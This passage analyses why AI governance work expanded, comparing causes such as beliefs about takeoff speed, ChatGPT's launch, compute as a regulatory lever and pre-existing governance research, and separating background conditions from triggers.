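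Scaling led people to different views of takeoff. One person in the LessWrong discussion had mostly ignored the kind of network behind GPT-3 until GPT-3 learned new patterns from a few examples and wrote passable computer code. People had widely considered it nearly impossible for machines to write code, and had seen this as the main obstacle to AI improving itself. Someone who reasoned this way could conclude from GPT-3 that AI would arrive sooner and that a fast takeoff was more likely.

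Scaling did not determine everything either. GovAI, CSET and Bostrom's policy centre all started before GPT-3. The US government restricted chip exports largely because of its rivalry with China. OpenAI's choice to put ChatGPT on a free website is the easiest cause to separate from the rest, because developers already had access to similar models.

### Permitting conditions and triggers

Some of these causes made a governance turn possible, while others triggered it at a particular time. Dry weather and a dropped match can both cause a forest fire, but only the match explains why it started when it did. A sharp rise after a single event is evidence about the trigger, but it is little evidence of how much the underlying conditions mattered, because they may have been in place for years.

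| Cause | What it predicts | How well that fits | Likely role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in gradual takeoff | More governance organisations soon after 2018, and few recruits who expect a fast takeoff | Poorly on dates, and MIRI is a clear exception | Made policy look more worthwhile and affected what people asked for |
| Short timelines and failing alignment research | Researchers leave technical work as they lose hope | Well for MIRI, but technical groups multiplied elsewhere | Trigger for a small, influential group |
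| ChatGPT | A sharp rise after November 2022, especially in advocacy | Well, except for the institutions that already existed | Main trigger |
| Compute as a lever | Growth as researchers work out how to control chips, and proposals that refer to compute | Weakly on dates, well on the content of proposals | Made regulation look feasible |
| Governance research on its own grounds | Steady growth before ChatGPT, whatever people think about takeoff | Well until 2022, but not for the tripling afterwards | Supplied experts and organisations |

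The rating in the table is for belief in gradual takeoff, but AI progress itself was also gradual. If AI had gone from useless to superhuman in a week, officials would have had no ChatGPT to try beforehand. In that sense, the events of 2023 depended on gradual progress, whether or not the people involved had heard of Christiano. But that progress came before takeoff, which could still be fast.
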